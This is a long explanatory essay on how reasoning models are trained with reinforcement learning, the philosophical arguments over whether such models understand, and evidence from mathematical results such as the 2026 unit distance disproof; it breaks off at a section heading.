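# Do Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning Understand, or Do They Imitate Patterns?

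## How reasoning models are trained, and how that differs from imitation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers, and learned to do so largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The first well-known family was OpenAI's o-series, which began in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These models solve problems in mathematics, programming and science that earlier language models could not, and people disagree about what the improvement consists of. Some researchers think the training produces an understanding of the problems. Others, including the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, think the models still match and combine patterns from the text they learned on, but do so more effectively. A third view is that reinforcement learning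 adds little ability and mainly makes a model choose well among things it could already do.

Much of the disagreement goes back to how the training works.

### Learning to predict text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, most of it by human authors, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to minimize

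$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. This quantity falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the text. It is imitation in a fairly literal sense. The best score goes to the model whose predictions match the text most closely, errors included: if a web page contains a botched proof, training on that page makes the botched proof more probable. Matching text can still take more than copying, since the token after "17 × 24 =" is easier to predict for a system that can multiply.

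A model with only this training is a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

A second stage, supervised fine-tuning, usually follows. The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers, with the same loss as before, so the model still learns to match text, only better text. Teaching reasoning this way requires someone to supply worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature paper on DeepSeek's models, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that this is slow and ties the model to the quality of its human examples. They add in the supplement that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them, so a model trained to copy the solutions gets no examples of the omitted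 steps.

### Rewarding the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does away with the worked solution and keeps only a means of checking the result. The model receives a problem and writes an attempt that ends in an answer. The text between the problem and the answer is its chain of thought. A program, the grader, then marks the answer. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this family of methods, gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The grader pulls out the number that the model put in a box at the end, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem it runs the code against test cases. Either way, the working earns nothing in itself. Training looks for the parameters that maximize the average mark:

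$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(q,o)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o$ is an attempt, $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and $r$ is the mark. The human text $x$ in the first formula has no counterpart here, because the model writes $o$ itself. The mark depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that switches between English and Chinese earns full marks if its answer is right, and a well-written attempt with an error in the last line earns zero.

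The formula does not settle how to turn marks into changes of the parameters. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As recently as August 2026, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) described it as a prevailing approach. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same question, the grader gives them marks $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt gets a score relative to its group, its advantage:

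$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update then changes the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

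The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old parameters, which produced it. The quantity grows as attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability too much in one update, and the last term penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. That is hard to estimate when the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it only compares finished attempts with each other.

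Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the prime-number problem and two of them end in 77. The marks are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6. The update makes each token in the two correct attempts more probable and each token in the six wrong ones less probable. The advantages for other numbers of correct attempts are as follows.

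| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. But when all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software commonly adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Kambhampati, who peer-reviewed the Nature paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that there is "no learning signal whatsoever" if every guess is wrong.

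This happens often. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts per question, that probability is 85%. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) proposed discarding every group that is all right or all wrong and sampling more problems until the batch is full. In a training run that *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes, this filter removed 60.7% of the groups. The filter saves computation but doesn't help with the hard problems, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for confining training to a narrow band of medium difficulty. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. The model can still improve, since practice on problems it solves one time in ten may help it solve others, but its first success at any problem has to come from its own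 sampling.

The advantage also applies to the attempt as a whole, so every token of a correct attempt gets the same push, including detours and dead ends. Kambhampati thinks it odd to train on outcomes alone and then assume that the model learned something about the process. His objection is a good reason not to read too much into any single chain of thought. It is weaker as an objection to the training itself, because a step that helps will appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. Over many groups, the pushes on useless steps tend to cancel while those on useful steps add up.

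The mechanics of this training are closer to imitation than the two objectives suggest. At the start of an update, GRPO moves the parameters in the direction that raises $\log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$, multiplied by the advantage $A_i$. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with the log-probability of the example answer, multiplied by one. In reinforcement learning, however, the model wrote the text, a grader decided its weight, and that weight can be negative, which makes the text less probable.

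### The o-series

OpenAI brought this kind of training to wide attention on September 12, 2024, when it released a preview of o1. The company reported in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The gap does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the two are different products and the announcement gives no score for o1 before that training.

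OpenAI previewed o3 that December and released it on April 16, 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used ten times as much computation as before, both for reinforcement learning and for the model's reasoning during use, and that performance was still rising. It had also used reinforcement learning to train o3 to decide when to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. When it released o3, OpenAI already planned to merge the o-series with its GPT models, and it has since retired o3.

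OpenAI has disclosed little about the method itself. The system card for o3, the safety document published with the model, describes "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" and lists broad kinds of data: public web text, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers. It does not name the algorithm, the reward or the training problems. OpenAI also chose to show users only a summary of o1's raw chain of thought. It cited the user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning without first training that reasoning to look acceptable. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, complained that outsiders could only speculate about how o1 and o3 worked. One has to look to DeepSeek for the details.

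### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a nearly pure case of training by reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, but neither the prompt nor the rewards specified what the reasoning should contain. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

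Over the training run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and only its most common answer counted. These scores compare the same model before and after training, a comparison missing for o1. Human entrants average about 38%. On MATH, another set of competition problems, the gain was largest at the hardest of the five levels, from about 55% to 90%. The test problems could have leaked into the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024, some months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions but concedes that this filter misses paraphrases.

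The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length, and they began to include checks, restarts and alternative approaches. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. Guo and colleagues counted ten reflective words, such as "verify", "mistake" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the run. Some of that increase may be due to the attempts getting longer. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues interpret this as a new form of reflection appearing at a particular stage. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and accuracy and length both jumped there, so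 the higher limit may partly explain the surge. Researchers also dispute whether base models already wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning.

"Without human examples" also needs a qualification, because the base model had read a great deal of worked mathematics and code on the web. DeepSeek found that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it added no such material on purpose. The base model's training text ends in July 2024, so it cannot include output from o1, which came out that September, but the model may well have learned from step-by-step solutions written by earlier models. Guo and colleagues credit this exposure for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort and improve.

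R1, the model that DeepSeek built for the public, mixes imitation and reinforcement learning much more. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched languages, so DeepSeek took several thousand of its correct attempts, had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational first person, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. That imitation stage alone brought the base model to 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and further rounds of both brought the finished R1 to 79.8%. A model can therefore gain much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by copying a few thousand good solutions that reinforcement learning has already found. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that R1's first-person style reflects how it was engineered and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

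Current frontier models are trained with an expanded version of this recipe that uses more computation, more kinds of problems, and tools. Lambert says the whole industry adopted the recipe after o1 and R1, and now calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of frontier training.

R1-Zero's grader checked each final answer against a reference answer or a set of test cases, but never compared the model's reasoning with anything a person had written. The only term in the objective that held the model near its starting point, the drift penalty, had a weight of just 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference copy used to measure drift with the latest version of the model. Training could therefore produce methods that no text contains. Yet the first attempts all came from a base model whose every parameter had been fitted to existing text, most of it human, and each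 later version learned from attempts by the version before it. The training record alone is therefore consistent with either a model that has come to understand the mathematics or one that has become very good at choosing, from an enormous stock of learned moves, those that tend to produce the right answer.

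## What would count as understanding

People may agree on which problems a model like R1-Zero can solve and still disagree about whether it understands mathematics, partly because they mean different things by "understanding." The word has at least five meanings in this debate, and a model could understand mathematics in one sense but not in another.

The least demanding standard for understanding is reliable performance on new cases. By this standard, a pocket calculator understands addition because it gets unfamiliar sums right.

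A stricter standard requires a compact internal model of how something works, from which many separate facts follow. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the growth of human understanding in these terms, using the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravity as an example. Ptolemy's scheme predicted the planets' positions fairly well, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a compact explanation.

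A person can also be right for the wrong reasons. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes correctly gets 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Understanding, in the sense of grasping reasons, means reaching the answer through what makes it correct. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust these systems.

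The two remaining meanings are more philosophical. One is that words connect to the world, so that "hamburger" relates to hamburgers and not just to other words. The other is conscious comprehension, the experience of seeing why something is so.

Researchers can test performance with new problems. They can look inside the network for a compact model, and they can test for reasons by changing a reasoning step or a cue and seeing whether the answer changes. The connection to the world is only partly testable. Researchers can check whether the network treats a photograph of a bridge and a description of it alike, but whether that is enough for meaning is a philosophical question. There is no accepted test for conscious comprehension.

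### Three arguments that good answers are not enough

The best-known argument against machine understanding is the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked alone in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to Searle, the sheets contain a story, background information and questions about the story, and the symbols he passes back answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

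According to the systems reply, the most common response, Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a rejoinder from the philosopher David Cole. People outside could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs play no part in them. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand it doesn't show that no one does.

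That rejoinder blocks Searle's proof but doesn't show that the room understands. Searle's argument applies equally to every program, however capable, so no benchmark score could count for or against it. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he says the computer's understanding is zero, like that of his car and his adding machine.

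The philosopher Ned Block's argument is more useful for experiments because it depends on how a particular machine works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it repeats the search using the whole exchange so far. The machine converses as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The player's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of talent. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent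 depends partly on what produces it.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that nobody has to think up the replies. He supposes that a program could model a human mind, a possibility cognitive science has not ruled out. Automatic transformations could then turn that program into a giant table. The table would be an optimized version of the program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This objection weakens Block's verdict on the table more than the principle behind it, since McDermott also looks at where the table's contents came from. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects on different grounds in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

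In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of doubt to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the islanders talk about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with any object. Bender and Koller conclude that training on the form of language alone cannot teach its meaning.

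The main reply is that much of meaning lies in the connections between concepts. Understanding "bachelor", for example, is largely a matter of knowing how it connects to "man" and "unmarried". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models learn such connections. This reply is most convincing for mathematics, since we don't learn what a prime number is through our senses, and understanding mathematics may consist mostly of knowing what follows from what. It is least convincing for a word like "tickle", Mitchell and Krakauer's example, because a model can use the word but has never had the sensation.

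The octopus is also a poor match for current models. It had access only to two people's conversation, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and weapons. Many models are now trained on images too. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, a model can also learn from whether a program passes its tests, which doesn't depend on what people have written about the program. This gives the model a narrow contact with something outside text, which the octopus lacked.

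### When a lookup table is impossible

Block's machine could exist only in principle, because its list of conversations would be too long to store. Size also rules out lookup tables for much smaller tasks. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, which a small model could memorize. A table for two ten-digit numbers would need about $10^{20}$ entries, so each of DeepSeek-V3-Base's 671 billion parameters would have to store about 150 million sums. The model also could not have seen most of these sums in training. Even if each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens had contained a different ten-digit sum, a random test question would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. A model that reliably gets such sums right must be calculating them somehow.

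The method could still be faulty. Suppose the model decides whether to carry a 1 into a column from the three columns to its right, and ignores anything further away. This goes wrong only when some column produces a carry and each of the next three columns adds up to exactly 9. In a sum of two random ten-digit numbers, the probability of that is about

$$7 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.3\%$$

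where 7 is the number of columns at which such a run can start, 0.45 is the chance that a column's digits add up to 10 or more, and 0.1 is the chance that they add up to 9. The faulty rule therefore scores about 99.7%, and a test of 100 random sums would miss the fault almost three times in four. But 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555, where the carry runs through every column, comes out as 9,999,990,000 when the answer is 10,000,000,000. A handful of sums chosen for their long carries would reveal more than thousands of random ones.

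### Degrees and kinds

The arguments of Searle, Block, and Bender and Koller all lead to a yes-or-no answer, and experts split almost evenly when they have to give one. In a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language-processing researchers, cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The survey predates reasoning models, and its question was about what is possible in principle.

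Mitchell and Krakauer prefer to speak of different modes of understanding. The human mode needs little data and relies on simple models with clear causes, while language models rely on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call those correlations spurious if they can do everything that human understanding does. They suggest that such systems may have a nonhuman form of understanding, better suited to some problems and worse suited to others. Mitchell still held a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that researchers lack adequate methods to measure. The risk in this approach is that any success could count as its own mode of understanding, and the word would then exclude nothing. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) tries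 to define understanding more precisely with a common framework that researchers can adapt by varying the questions, answers and explanations.

Beckmann and Queloz judge understanding by a model's internal workings. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. Understanding the state of the world connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as when a model trained on moves in the board game Othello maintains a record of the board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

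Their main example of the highest level is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which wraps round like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorized its training examples, answering them perfectly but doing poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, which wrap round automatically. They disabled this circuit, and then everything except this circuit, at different points in training. These tests showed that the circuit had formed gradually while the network was still using memorized answers. The jump in accuracy came later, as the network lost those memorized answers. The jump occurred only when training also penalized large weights, which favors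 simple solutions.

This network very clearly meets the second standard, a compact internal model, and it meets the first within its tiny subject. It also shows that the same system can move from a table to a rule. Beckmann and Queloz add that such a rule is fixed once training ends. They call the separate ability to find a new rule while working on an unfamiliar problem "fluid understanding", and they think language models are weaker at it.

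### Pattern matching and reasoning can coexist

Reasoning can include pattern matching, though much of the dispute assumes that a model does one or the other. A child who adds two ten-digit numbers recalls single-digit sums from a memorized table of 100 and follows a rule for carrying, and neither would give the answer alone. Similarly, a mathematician who sees that a problem calls for induction has recognized a pattern before starting the proof.

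Large language models can combine several methods on a single problem. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by running several calculations in parallel. One puts the total at roughly 92, another gives the last digit as 5, and a third gives the last two digits as 95. Combined, these results give 95. The model neither looks up the sum in a memorized table nor uses the method taught in school. When Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that matter only for particular inputs, the model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability in logic. So one model can contain both memorized material and more general methods, and the two can be partly separable.

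Mechanisms within a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are believable can overwhelm it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding a bad shortcut.

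Even Kambhampati does not treat pattern matching and reasoning as mutually exclusive. He places what he calls approximate retrieval, in which a model loosely matches and stitches together patterns from its training text, "somewhere in the middle" between the two, though nearer to pattern matching. Evidence that a model uses patterns is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reason. It is more informative to find out which method produced a given answer and on which problems that method fails.

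### Wishful mnemonics

People can prejudge these questions by the names they choose. McDermott, who later defended the giant table, warned against such names in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", calling them "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

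Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the warning to tests, which researchers tend to name after the skill they hope to measure. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, for example, each item gives an argument and two statements, and the task is to choose the statement that fits the argument. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of guessing. It had relied on a shortcut, a surface feature that gives the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

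Using the names "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" also assumes that the text a model writes before its answer is reasoning, which remains to be shown. Using "autocomplete" or "mimicry" assumes the opposite with no more justification, and "approximate retrieval" is a hypothesis that needs evidence too.

### Signs that can be measured

Researchers can test experimentally for five signs of understanding without first agreeing on what the word means. None of these signs is evidence for or against conscious experience, and they can't refute Searle's Chinese room argument.

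- *Solving what the base model could not.* If a reasoning model solves problems that its base model fails even in hundreds of attempts, the training has probably added an ability. This is evidence about where an ability came from, and the base model may already have understood some of what it could solve.
- *Composition.* Researchers look for two skills that a model has learned separately and set it problems that need both. Memorized solutions are little help with a new combination. The difficulty is to be sure that the combination really is new to a model that has read much of the web.
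- *Robustness.* The experimenter changes the numbers, wording or length of a problem so that the same method still works, as with the long carries. A sharp drop in accuracy points to a shortcut or a faulty rule, unless something duller explains it, such as a limit on the length of the answer.
- *Reasoning that causes the answer.* If deleting or altering a step in the chain of thought changes the answer accordingly, the model was relying on that step. If nothing changes, the step was probably unnecessary, though the model may have done equivalent work internally.
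- *Internal structure.* Researchers search the network for a representation of the problem or a circuit that carries out a method, and then alter it. If the output changes as the method predicts, the model was using it. A circuit that explains one kind of sum in a small network, however, may reveal little about how a large model writes a proof.

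## The case that reinforcement learning produces understanding

The theoretical case for understanding starts from what reinforcement learning rewards. Imitation training rewards a model for sounding like its sources, but a grader that checks only the final answer gives no credit for sounding right. Methods that reach correct answers should therefore gradually displace methods that only look convincing.

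A small calculation gives an idea of how strong this pressure is. Suppose a model has two ways of attacking a type of problem. It uses a sound method with probability $x$ and a shortcut the rest of the time, and these give the right answer on fractions $a$ and $b$ of the training problems. Its average mark is $J = xa + (1-x)b$. If an internal score $\theta$ sets the probability through $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope that training follows is

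$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = x(1-x)(a-b)$$

The slope is positive whenever the sound method is more accurate, so training shifts the model toward it. But the slope is close to zero if $x$ is, since a model that rarely tries the sound method is rarely rewarded for it. The slope is also close to zero if the shortcut is nearly as accurate. The faulty carrying rule that looks back only three columns gets 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, so the correct rule's accuracy is only 0.003 higher, and on problems without long carries the two rules are equally accurate. The argument is good when the training problems are varied and hard enough that shortcuts fail, and much weaker otherwise.

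A learner that works by trial and error can also surpass human experts, as game-playing programs have. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network to imitate expert players. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it.

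The analogy is imperfect because AlphaGo Zero started from random play and could generate any number of games with exact scores, whereas a reasoning model starts from human text and needs a supply of problems. A program that plays at a superhuman level can also have a surprising weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a very strong program that had learned from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo to make serious blunders, and human experts could use the same strategy.

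Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, is one of the best-known advocates of the view that these models really reason. When Quanta Magazine asked whether one model's famous proof had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, he answered that the model is "reasoning like a human would" and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. His colleague Mehtaab Sawhney described the proof as something "which really resembles how I work". Arul Shankar, a number theorist outside OpenAI, studied the proof and wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out.

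Bubeck makes a weaker claim about the model's originality than Shankar does. He told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" but "executed like an amazing mathematician". He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it, so his position rests more on results than on a theory of understanding.

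### What mathematicians saw in 2025

An earlier assessment was less favorable. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 raw chains of thought that o3-mini-high, a small model in OpenAI's o-series, had written on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer. The readers agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about two-thirds of the problems they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant theorems, even where the problem's author had disguised which ones applied, which takes more than memorization. But about three-quarters of the chains contained invented or misremembered material, and one reader compared the model to a well-read graduate student who recognizes the relevant material but is "unable to extend or apply it in a novel way".

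Some of the correct answers were also partly guesses. In one case the model found a pattern, made a correct conjecture, and used it without trying to prove it. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so the guess earned full credit.

A proof leaves much less room for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, because the reasoning is the answer. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct value, 1/4, but a proof with an invalid step like that is itself invalid. When the problem is open, there is also no solution on the web for a model to memorize. For both reasons, the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are the main evidence for the view that reinforcement learning produces understanding.

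### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid, so that one unit reaches across many grid steps in many directions. If neighboring grid points are 1 apart, a point well inside the grid has 8 others at distance $\sqrt{5}$, 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$ and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. Here $65 = 5 \times 13$ and $1105 = 5 \times 13 \times 17$, and each additional prime of this type doubles the number of directions. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to grow. Erdős's best balance gave

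$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

Most experts believed him. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that everyone in the field had worked on the problem. Few people seriously looked for a counterexample, even though the best proven upper limit, a constant times $n^{4/3}$ from 1984, left plenty of room for one.

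OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had found one while being tested on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or embedded in software that searches through proof strategies. The model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

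Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 factors into $(2+i)(2-i)$, and such factors produce the extra directions. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplify the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They take a number system whose elements have $f$ complex coordinates, each of which is a position in a plane. A suitable prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors in this system, and choosing among the factors in every pair gives a number of combinations that grows exponentially with $f$. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the system, but a counting argument guarantees exponentially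 many numbers of absolute value 1. In the systems they use, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them, so two elements that differ by such a number are one unit apart in every coordinate. They then take the elements in a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane where these pairs are still one unit apart.

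Roughly speaking, the set has at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f$ pairs, where $B$ is larger than $A$ and neither depends on $f$. The number of pairs is therefore at least

$$(\text{number of points})^{\log B/\log A}$$

and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount however large $f$ becomes. In the simplified version that amount is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed amount refutes the conjecture. All this requires number systems that grow without their elements becoming too thinly spread, and a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s supplies them.

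Sawin explains that specialists had not followed this path because the natural first step is to choose one richer number system and let the points spread out within it. That calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one chooses, so specialists had no reason to think from it that changing the system could help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using families of number systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The model spent most of its chain of thought on possible counterexamples. At one point it wrote that the enormous size of these systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". According to Shankar, it ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked the proof out methodically once it reached the crucial one.

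People chose the problems, and the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt. People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and outside mathematicians simplified the proof considerably. The model had used several primes, carefully balanced against the size of the number system, and Sawin saw that one prime is enough. Daniel Litt, who knows the relevant number theory, checked the original proof and was soon convinced. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later computer-checked version in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two older theorems. A separate system, Aleph Prover, produced a version of about 33,000 lines with the same two assumptions.

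There is much less evidence about how the model found the proof. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with Codex. OpenAI's account also doesn't compare the model with a version from before reinforcement learning. The proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence that the model reasons like a person. It can't by itself show that reinforcement learning produced the ability.

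### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

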